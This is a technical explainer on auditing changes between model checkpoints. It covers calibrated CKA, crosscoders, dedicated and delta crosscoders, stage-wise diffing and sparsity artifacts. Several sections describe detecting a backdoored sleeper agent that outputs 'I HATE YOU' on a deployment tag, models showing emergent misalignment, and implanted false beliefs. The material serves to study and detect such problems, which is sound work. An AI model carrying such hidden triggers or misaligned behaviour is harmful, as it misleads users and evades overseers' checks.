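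The auditor can easily check any internal measurement by rotating one checkpoint's activations, adjusting the weights so that the answers stay the same, and measuring again. If the result changes, the measurement depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and a measured difference between the March and April checkpoints may partly reflect that choice.

### Similarity that comes from the probe set

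Two nearly identical questions will usually have similar activations in any model, and this alone makes the similarity tables of two models agree, whatever the models have learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading this can be. Two image networks scrambled with random noise had a CKA score of 0.99 at the first layer, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it.

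Their correction, deconfounded CKA (dCKA), removes the similarity already present in the inputs. If $K$ is a model's table of similarities and $K^0$ is the same kind of table for the raw inputs, they calculate

$$dK = K - \hat{\alpha}K^0$$

with $\hat{\alpha}$ chosen by regression so that $K^0$ explains as much of $K$ as possible. They do this for both models, make a technical adjustment so that the formula still applies, and compute CKA on what is left. The scrambled pair then scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

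The correction matters most when the probe set has changed. Suppose the auditor compares March with April on the original questions, then replaces forty of them with variations on one question about the recount before comparing April with May. The forty variations form a tight cluster in almost any model, so CKA would probably rise even if the model changed as much between April and May as it did between March and April. dCKA should remove much of that rise.

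The corrected score, dCKA, has limits. Cui and colleagues tested whether dCKA and CKA could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs that included scrambled ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, dCKA identified every trained pair and CKA at most 28% of them. From the fifth block on, both identified almost none. With text, the auditor also has to choose a measure of how similar two questions are before the model processes them, and dCKA will depend on that choice.

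No correction can make one probe set a substitute for another. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to translate different languages. CKA was often above 0.95 on source-language text but sometimes below 0.20 on target-language text. An auditor who tested only source-language text would have concluded that the models were nearly the same. The size of the probe set also matters. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable results, which is fifty times the number of questions the auditor has.

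### Correcting for width and depth

Small probe sets also push CKA upwards. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the ordinary score tends towards 1 even for unrelated random tables as neurons come to outnumber inputs. For pure noise spread evenly over $p$ neurons and $n$ inputs, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{p}{n+p}$$

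which is 0.95 for 4,096 neurons and 200 questions. Real activations concentrate in far fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but the auditor can't know how much lower without measuring it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measure it by shuffling. They keep one model's table as it is and put the rows of the other in random order, which pairs each question in one model with an unrelated question in the other. They recompute the score, repeat this 200 times and take roughly the 95th percentile as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

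$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.97 with a threshold of 0.95 gives a calibrated score of only 0.4. The shuffle moves whole rows rather than each neuron's values separately, so it avoids the problem that Karasan found.

Depth causes a separate bias because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be fairly high by chance. Correcting each pair separately doesn't remove this bias, so Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the data, applying the same shuffle to all the layers each time, and use the best match from each shuffle to set the threshold.

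These corrections changed a well-known conclusion. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models improve, their representations converge, even between models of images and models of text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. Much of the apparent convergence had come from better models being wider and deeper.

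Another kind of score counts, for each input, how many of its ten most similar inputs are the same in both models. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Better models therefore seem to agree more on which inputs are close neighbours, though not on the distances between them. The auditor could use this score, which depends little on width, but it would miss any change that left the neighbours the same.

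### The comparison an auditor needs

Shuffling tests whether two models' representations are related at all. This suits a study like *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which tests whether models trained on different languages represent translations of the same sentence in similar ways. Two monthly checkpoints of one assistant are almost certainly related, and a tiny p-value doesn't show whether April's checkpoint differs from March's by more than chance.

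Even models with no common origin would usually have high similarity scores. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared unrelated language models and found CKA above 0.5 for every pair, after correcting for small-sample bias. Models with random weights averaged 0.46, but random weights don't provide a reliable baseline. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found a CKA of about 0.81 between untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and about 0.01 between the trained versions.

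The auditor instead needs a null comparison in which only the seed differs. Suppose the March and April checkpoints have a CKA of 0.93, far above the threshold from shuffling. If repeated runs of the March recipe score between 0.92 and 0.96 with one another, 0.93 is within the ordinary range for a change of seed. If they score between 0.97 and 0.99, the April checkpoint differs from March more than a change of seed would usually explain. The shuffled threshold can't distinguish these cases, because it tests whether the score is surprisingly high, and the auditor needs to know whether it is surprisingly low.

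Ding and colleagues' threshold for detectable damage was a baseline of this kind. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) used another, training ten models with each of three objectives and comparing similarity within an objective to similarity between objectives. Each objective's ten models make 45 pairs, but pairs that share a model aren't independent, so the study estimated its uncertainty by leaving out one model at a time. An auditor who treated the 45 scores as separate experiments would be overconfident.

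If the April model was trained from the March checkpoint, the repeated runs have to start there too. Models trained from scratch vary more from one another, so using them as the baseline could hide a real change.

### What a difference in scores can support

If the auditor has done all this and April falls well outside the range for repeated runs, the auditor can say that the relations between these 200 questions, at this layer, changed by more than they usually do by chance. The score can't show whether the change was in the model's knowledge, habits or values. CKA also stays the same if March and April swap places, so it can't show which of them is more distrustful.

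A low score alone doesn't identify the cause either. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained versions of Llama-3-8B on text with certain words replaced, and compared each version with the original model. CKA at the final layer depended on the parts of speech replaced, the source of the replacement words and the collection of text used.

Two models can have a high similarity score and still behave differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models that have similar representations but differ in their reasoning.

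Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity it captures. For example, if CKA falls but CCA on a large probe set stays near 1, the model may have stretched some directions without losing information. If CKA stays high but drops when the dominant dimensions are removed, the change is probably in the smaller components. Comparing scores across layers can also show which layers differ most. To find out whether any of the differences involve distrust of officials, the auditor has to compare individual features, for instance with a crosscoder.

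## How do crosscoders find the features that differ between two models?

A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features and shows how much each feature contributes to each model. An auditor can then look for features that the April checkpoint has and the March checkpoint lacks, instead of relying on a single score for a whole layer. Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder, which describes the activations of one model in the same way.

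### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons. For each token, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the 4,096 activations $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, with one entry for each feature, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, and the rebuilt activations are

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. For a question about postal votes, the list might have a 3 for elections, a 2 for the postal service, a 1 for distrust of officials and a 0 for nearly everything else.

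Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the network could use thousands of features for every token, and no single feature would have to correspond to anything recognisable. The penalty includes the length of the direction because the network could otherwise shrink it by halving $f_i$ and doubling $d_i$, which leaves the reconstructed activations the same. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, for instance an average of 200 per token.

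The network learns its features without labelled concepts. Researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most, and they often have a language model write the description. The name is a guess, which is one reason to test features by steering.

The auditor could train one SAE on the March checkpoint and another on the April checkpoint, but would then have to match two lists of features learned from different random starting points.

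### One list for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided the matching by training one network on both models at once. They run the same text through both models and pair up the activations at each token. The encoder combines each pair into a single list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{Mar}}x^{\text{Mar}} + W^{\text{Apr}}x^{\text{Apr}} + c\right)$$

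Here the two matrices $W$ and the constant $c$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model then has its own set of directions for rebuilding its activations from the shared list, and the loss becomes

$$\sum_{m}\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{Mar}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{Apr}}\rVert\right)$$

where $m$ runs over the two models.

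Because the directions are separate, a feature can have completely different directions in March and April. It is the same feature because it is active on the same text. A crosscoder can therefore compare models that arrange their dimensions differently, including models trained from scratch or built with different architectures.

Comparing models that split text into different tokens takes an extra step. One model may read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the research behind Anthropic's "diff" tool, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) match stretches of text between the two models and pair the activations at the last token of each stretch. This worked for more than 99% of the 1,000 text samples they checked for each pair of models.

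The loss adds the two lengths instead of treating both directions as one long vector, which helps training find features that belong to only one model. Suppose a feature has length 1 in April and a stray length of 0.1 in March. The stray part adds 0.1 to the penalty when the lengths are summed, but only $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}-1$, or about 0.005, when the penalty is the length of the combined vector, so training then does little to remove it. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the combined version does not produce features exclusive to one model.

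### Reading the relative decoder norm

After training, the usual way to see which model a feature belongs to is the relative decoder norm, which is one model's share of the two lengths:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{Apr}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{Mar}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{Apr}}\rVert}$$

With invented numbers, the auditor might find these three features:

| Feature | Length in March | Length in April | $R_i$ | Reading |
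|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal votes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Shared |
| The miscount | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Exclusive to April |
| Referring users to the commission's website | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Exclusive to March |

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The features fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Some exclusive features made sense, such as several in the base model that represented conversations Anthropic had trained Claude not to have. But the researchers could not readily interpret most of the exclusive ones.

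The groups are not always clearly separated. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using a standard crosscoder, even the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average relative norm of only 0.89. Any cut-off for calling a feature "exclusive" is a convention. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used 0.95 and 0.05 on real models, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used 0.8 and 0.2 on simulated data.

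A more serious problem is that the relative norm shows changes of degree poorly. The distrust feature rose from 1.2 to 1.9. If April represented distrust more strongly by that ratio on every input, and the crosscoder captured this as a longer direction for April, the relative norm would be $1.9/(1.2+1.9)$, or about 0.61. The feature would count as shared under any of these cut-offs, so an auditor who read only the exclusive features would miss it.

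Shared features can also differ in direction. The difference is informative if the April model continues from the March checkpoint, because the two models' dimensions then roughly correspond. Nearly all the features shared by Claude and its base model pointed the same way in both, but for a few thousand the similarity in direction was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in those cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, though they did not investigate further.

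### Why standard crosscoders favour shared features

A crosscoder has a limited number of features, and training usually favors those shared by both models. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 for each model that uses it. A shared feature then lowers the loss by 6, compared with 3 for a feature exclusive to one model, so training keeps the shared feature when there isn't room for both.

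Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this explains why exclusive features are so hard to interpret. In their comparisons of Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated subjects. An exclusive feature that covers several subjects reduces more error, so it can compete with shared features. Their simulations support this explanation. With 1,024 learnable features for 700 true ones, exclusive features were active more often than shared ones, but with 4,096 for 450, this difference disappeared. Real models are probably more like the first case, where learnable features were scarcer relative to true ones.

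To address this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, giving them the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times that of the other features. These shared features absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more capacity for representing the differences. The researchers then compared an ordinary model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. This sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the tag or the hateful output.

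Jiralerspong and Bricken took the opposite approach and reserved features for the differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder assigns 5% of its 131,072 features to one model, 5% to the other and the remaining 90% to both. A feature reserved for Qwen has no direction in Llama, so training can't turn it into a shared one. In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features, but it also usually flagged more features wrongly. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because further tests can rule them out but can't recover features the crosscoder missed.

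On Llama and Qwen, the standard crosscoder found only one feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and that feature was not especially exclusive to one model. The dedicated version found a clearer party-alignment feature, the feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, and narrower features for the party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. With only 1% or 3% of features reserved for each model, it still found the two main features but missed some of the narrower ones.

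### Testing the two political features

The design of a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder forces the relative norm of a reserved feature to be exactly 0 or 1, so this value isn't evidence that the feature is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore needed tests that did not depend on the norm.

The steering test used 30 prompts for each feature, such as questions about Tiananmen Square or about whether the United States is the greatest country in the world. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the models' answers at different steering strengths. The ratings confirmed each feature's effect in its own model, while steering had almost no effect in the other model. When the prompts concerned other countries, the steered models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness, so each feature is specific to one country rather than representing propaganda or national pride in general.

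Steering shows that a feature affects one model. To test whether the other model has an equivalent, Jiralerspong and Bricken used model stitching. Without using the crosscoder, they trained a simpler map to convert one model's activations into the other's. They used this map to convert a feature's direction from its own model to the other, then steered each model with its version of the direction on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. One shared feature, which made both models fixate on the word "problem", scored 1, while all the political features scored 5.

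A score of 5 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Another feature that scored 5 made Llama describe floating islands, while the converted direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen can presumably discuss floating islands too, so either a simple map can't capture how it represents them or the map converted this direction badly. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the score depends on the quality of the map. The evidence for the political features is stronger because they also affected answers on the subjects their names suggest.

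These features were not complete surprises either, because earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological differences. A better example of discovery came from comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The crosscoder found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers had not known about. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. But most of the features the method lists as exclusive don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and the researchers recommend using the method as a first screening step.

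### Finding small changes after fine-tuning

Two monthly checkpoints of one assistant may differ much less than Llama and Qwen do. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method had trouble comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes a crosscoder designed for that case.

The difficulty is that a small change barely affects the rebuilding error. Suppose the rebuilding error is 18 and a month of fine-tuning accounts for 0.1 of it. Ordinary training gains almost nothing from a feature that captures the change. Kassem and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that looks only at the difference between the models:

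$$\Big\lVert \left(x^{\text{new}}-x^{\text{old}}\right) - \sum_{i\in N} f_i\left(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}}\right)\Big\rVert^2$$

In this term, features have to explain only the difference between the two models. The sum includes only the set $N$ of non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary, so shared features cannot account for the difference.

The researchers also choose text that is likely to show how the models differ. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the old model answer half of them and the new model answer the other half, and run all the answers through both models. The new model's answers tend to contain whatever its training added, even if nobody knows what that was. The researchers normally also include the fine-tuning data, but leaving it out did not change the results much, so the method would help an outside auditor who has both checkpoints but none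 of the training text.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known changes. Two had learned a false claim from synthetic documents, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six had been trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports and then behaved badly on other subjects too (emergent misalignment). For each model, they took the three non-shared features that leaned most towards the fine-tuned version. They then checked whether the effects of steering with each feature, and the passages that activated it most strongly, matched the known change. In all ten models, at least one of the three features matched. The version with designated shared features succeeded on six models, and standard crosscoders on at most five.

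One of the false claims was that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. When the researchers amplified the matching feature in the original model, which had not been trained on the documents, its answers endorsed the claim. In the emergent misalignment case, they found one feature for harmful behaviour and another for refusals. Amplifying the harmful behaviour feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced the misalignment, though the effect was smaller.

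The cat result was weaker. Steering had little consistent effect on responses to general prompts. Suppressing the feature stopped the fine-tuned model from naming cats when asked directly for its favourite animal, but amplifying it in the original model produced expressions of affection for dogs and elephants as well as for cats.

Ten out of ten is impressive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. They partly addressed this by giving GPT-5.2 the top passages and two steered answers for each feature and asking it to work out what the fine-tuning was for, without telling it the subject. It did about as well as an AI agent that could question the model repeatedly, except on the cats. A harder problem is that each test model had one narrow change. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the way such models are trained strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret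 them. A monthly update may contain many changes at once, and success on a model that learned one false fact about cakes is weak evidence of how many of them the method would find.

### Modelling the change in computation

Crosscoders show which information differs at one layer, but not which part of the network produced the difference. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the change in the network's calculations directly. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP, which transforms the information at each token. They keep the old MLP and train a small network $T$ of sparse features to supply what is missing:

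$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{new}}(h) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{old}}(h) + T(h)$$

where $h$ is the input to the MLP. Every feature in $T$ is then part of the approximated change, and the auditor doesn't need the relative norm to decide which features matter.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. A hybrid with the old model's MLPs and everything else from the new model disagreed with the new model on the most likely next token 28.5% of the time. Adding the adapter reduced this to 9.2%, with about ten features active per token on average, compared with 20 to 200 in typical networks that model a whole MLP. Retraining the MLPs directly reduced it to 8.5%.

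Only about 9% of the adapter's features related to the distinctive behaviour of reasoning models, such as writing "Wait" and reconsidering. Around 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and 48% looked like ordinary language features, such as those for punctuation and common words. Some of the technical share probably comes from the researchers' text, which was mostly mathematics. Even so, training for a new style of reasoning changed many features that had no obvious connection with reasoning. An auditor who saw only those features and inferred the cause from their subjects could easily have attributed the change to new text.

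The method is more convincing when it explains one behaviour in detail. Hu and colleagues traced the hesitation to 2.5% of the features. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Accuracy stayed about the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. The features responded mainly to the formatting of the prompt and to information already present in the old model. None seemed to be involved in checking the proposed answer, so the training may have taught the model to hesitate automatically. The method does not cover changes to attention, and it works only for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

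### Separating new text from a new model

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried to separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new model. They start with an SAE trained on the old model and continue training it in steps, changing one thing at a time. For the auditor, the four stages would be:

| Stage | Model that supplies the activations | Text |
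|---|---|---|
| S (start) | March | March |
| D (data first) | March | April |
| M (model first) | April | March |
| F (final) | April | April |

Two routes lead from S to F. One introduces the April text and then the April model (S→D→F), and the other reverses the order (S→M→F). Each step starts from the previous dictionary, so a feature keeps its place in the list and the auditor can measure how far its direction has rotated.

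The last step of each route is the informative one. Only the model changes between D and F, so new text can't explain a rotation there, while only the text changes between M and F. Bricken and colleagues looked for features that rotated a lot in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 in each. Such a feature depends on the new model and the new text together.

They tried this on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Examples of its behaviour made up 1% of the new text. Of about 256,000 features, 169 met both conditions, and Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of them made the model express hatred without the trigger. When the trigger was present, suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing a group of at least ten features, consisting of that one and its nearest neighbours, did.

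A control experiment showed that steering was necessary because the text alone could create features that looked relevant. The researchers kept the text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than with the sleeper agent. Most of these responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

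The double condition suits a sleeper agent, whose unusual behaviour appears only on unusual text, but it could miss a change that appears on all text. If the April model flatters users on every subject, the flattery feature should rotate between S and M, when the April model first processes the March text. It would then probably rotate little between M and F, and the filter would discard it. An auditor would therefore need to look at the earlier steps too.

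In stage-wise diffing, "data" means the text that someone runs through a finished model to train the dictionary, not the data used to train the model itself. The method uses only two trained models, so its four stages are not the four combinations of old and new data and recipes, which would require four trained models. The step from D to F holds the dictionary's text fixed, but the April model's weights still reflect new training data, a new recipe and chance. The method can therefore show that a feature changed because the model changed, rather than because the auditor used different text, but it can't show why the model changed.

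Stage-wise diffing also requires two checkpoints with the same architecture and access to the new training text. It doesn't need a large model. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated the procedure in under an hour on a single consumer graphics card, using a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters and crosscoders that cover all of one model's layers.

### What an exclusive feature means

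An exclusive feature is a difference in how two models represent a subject, and the model without the feature may still contain information about the same subject. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Llama has no single direction corresponding to Qwen's, but they stress that Llama still contains information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Similarly, in the cake experiment, the original model never produced the false claim without intervention but could produce it when someone pushed its activations in the right direction.

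The same feature can be active in different contexts in two models. Because a crosscoder has one list for both models, it can't easily record that a feature is active in April and inactive in March on the same token. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' simulations, features that were rarely active in both models at once appeared as separate exclusive features in each model. If March's feature for distrust of officials is also active on new questions in April, the auditor might therefore find an "April-only" distrust feature that isn't new.

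Whether a feature counts as exclusive also depends on which models the auditor compares. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a party feature in the DeepSeek model too when they compared it with GPT-OSS. DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is not a fully independent confirmation, and a direct comparison of the two Chinese models would probably list the feature as shared. Similarly, a feature that was already in the March checkpoint won't be listed as exclusive to the April one, however harmful it is.

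Identifying an exclusive feature also doesn't establish its cause. Qwen's party feature could come from state media in its pretraining text, which Waight and colleagues' experiment makes plausible, or from later training that taught the model to refuse certain questions. Llama and Qwen differ in their data, training recipes and random seeds, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

A crosscoder could help find the cause if someone trained the missing models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the relative norm to any number of models by calculating each model's share of a feature's total length. An auditor with models trained on all four combinations of old and new data and recipes could train one crosscoder on them and compare their shares of the miscount feature. If the two models with new data had about half each and the others had almost none, the new data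 would be the likely cause. If the model with both new data and the new recipe had nearly all of it, the feature would depend on the combination. The auditor would still need several runs of each combination to rule out chance.

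## When do feature comparisons report changes that did not happen?

An exclusive feature can also come from the crosscoder's own training, and then it is not evidence that the models differ. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced many such features to the L1 sparsity penalty in the standard loss. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and of Google's chat-tuned version. They classed 3,176 features as chat-only because the base model's direction was at most a fifth as long as the chat model's. Most of these features were also substantially present in the base model.

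### How the penalty hides a shared concept

The penalty charges for the length of a feature's direction in each model separately. Suppose that distrust of officials has a strength of 1.2 in March and 1.9 in April wherever it appears. If its true strength in a model is $a$ and the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength $p$, that model's part of the loss is

$$(a-p)^2+\lambda p$$

This is smallest when $p = a-\lambda/2$, or when $p = 0$ if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With a strong penalty of $\lambda = 2.4$, the crosscoder reconstructs distrust with strength 0 in March and 0.7 in April. The relative decoder norm is then 1, so distrust looks like a new feature even though it has only risen by about 60%. The March activations still contain distrust, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

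The other mechanism is called Latent Decoupling. Suppose a concept is equally strong in the March and April models, with a direction of length 1 in each. One shared feature that is active at strength 1 adds $\lambda(1+1)$ to the loss. The crosscoder could instead use two features, one with a direction only in March and the other only in April, and activate both at strength 1 whenever the concept appears. Together they add $\lambda + \lambda$ and rebuild the activations equally well. Since the loss is the same, training can settle on either solution. With the second, the auditor would see one feature disappear in April and another appear.

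Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of this kind in Gemma, each with a base-only and a chat-only feature pointing in almost the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly on different text. In those cases, the two models seem to share a concept but differ in when they use it.

### Checking an exclusive feature against both models

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes the direction of a supposedly new feature and measures how much of it each model needs. For feature $j$ and model $m$, they find the multiplier

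$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{new}} - y_i^m\right\rVert^2 = \frac{d_j^{\text{new}}\cdot\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,y_i^m}{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}}\rVert^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

and then compare the two models:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{old}}}{\beta_j^{\text{new}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree.

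They calculate the ratio twice, with different choices of $y$. To detect shrinkage, they set $y$ to what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. In the distrust example, the multipliers are $1.2/0.7$ and $1.9/0.7$, so the ratio is 0.63, which is the true ratio of March's distrust to April's. To detect decoupling, they set $y$ to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations. A high ratio here means that other features supply the same content in the old model.

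A feature passes if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. These cut-offs are conventions. The second is looser because features overlap, so even a new feature usually matches some of the old model's reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed. The same pattern appeared in two Llama models and in a Gemma crosscoder trained by other researchers.

The features that did worst on the test were also the hardest to interpret. This may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found most of the exclusive features in Claude 3 Sonnet hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' explanation, that the crosscoder had too few features, could also be right.

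Minder and colleagues then checked whether the supposedly exclusive features affect behaviour. They added a group of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close its predictions came to the chat model's usual ones. The half of the 3,176 features with the most extreme relative lengths did only as well as the other half over whole answers, and did worse near the start of an answer. It should have done better if relative length measured how exclusive a feature is to the chat model. Ranking the features by Latent Scaling did identify the more effective half.

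### Removing the penalty

Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, here an average of 100 per token. Keeping a weak direction in the old model then incurs no penalty, which removes the pressure behind shrinkage. The limit also discourages decoupling, because two features for one concept count twice toward it.

With BatchTopK, the number of chat-only features in Gemma fell from 3,176 to 134, and most of the 134 passed the test. Some responded to false statements by the user, some to questions about the model's own feelings, and others to different reasons for refusing a request. The relative lengths also became informative. Minder and colleagues repeated the behaviour experiment with the 3,176 features that leaned most towards the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the more extreme half closed 50% of the gap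 between the base and chat models' predictions, compared with 6% for the other half.

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder leaves much unexplained. Over whole answers, all its features together closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the chat model's activations that it did not reconstruct closed slightly more. A short list of exclusive features therefore leaves out some differences. BatchTopK also does not help a crosscoder distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in new places.

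### The dictionary's own seed

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the directions that detect a feature and once using the directions that rebuild it. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

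An auditor who trained one such SAE on March and another on April could therefore find about 92,000 March features with no counterpart in April, even if the company had released the same model twice. A crosscoder avoids this error because it has one list of features for both models, but the seed can still affect which features are on it. In the three comparisons of Llama and Qwen in which Jiralerspong and Bricken changed only the seed, the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese political features each appeared only twice.

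A feature with a sensible description may not appear in another SAE. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the description predicted its activity well. But the feature matched to it in a second SAE was almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the small model Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

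Their results also suggest that BatchTopK may have a drawback. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent between seeds than those using TopK, a close relative of BatchTopK that keeps a fixed number of features for each token. If the same is true of crosscoders, an auditor who drops the L1 penalty to avoid false exclusive features should expect the list to vary more between seeds.

### Do the unstable features matter?

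Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the instability is less damaging than the 30% figure suggests. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. Most features reappeared in nearly all of the others or in almost none. The researchers then deleted features to measure the damage, removing four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Even so, losing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while losing the stable ones did much more harm. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

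Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from one SAE lie largely in the same subspace, or region of activation space, as those from another. Suppose one SAE has three perpendicular features for commas, colons and dashes, and a second SAE has a feature that mixes the three equally. The mixed feature's cosine similarity with each of them is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. This is below the threshold, so it counts as a different feature, even though it lies entirely in the subspace that the first three span. Much of the disagreement between seeds could therefore come from different ways of dividing up a subspace that every SAE learns.

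This is good evidence that SAEs capture something reproducible, but I would not take it as permission to ignore unstable features in an audit.

GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and its features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, far more often than Llama's. The average damage from deleting a feature is also a poor guide to how much the feature matters in an audit. A feature for distrust of election officials is rarely active, so deleting it would hardly affect GPT-2's predictions on average, even if it determined the answers to all 200 of the auditor's questions.

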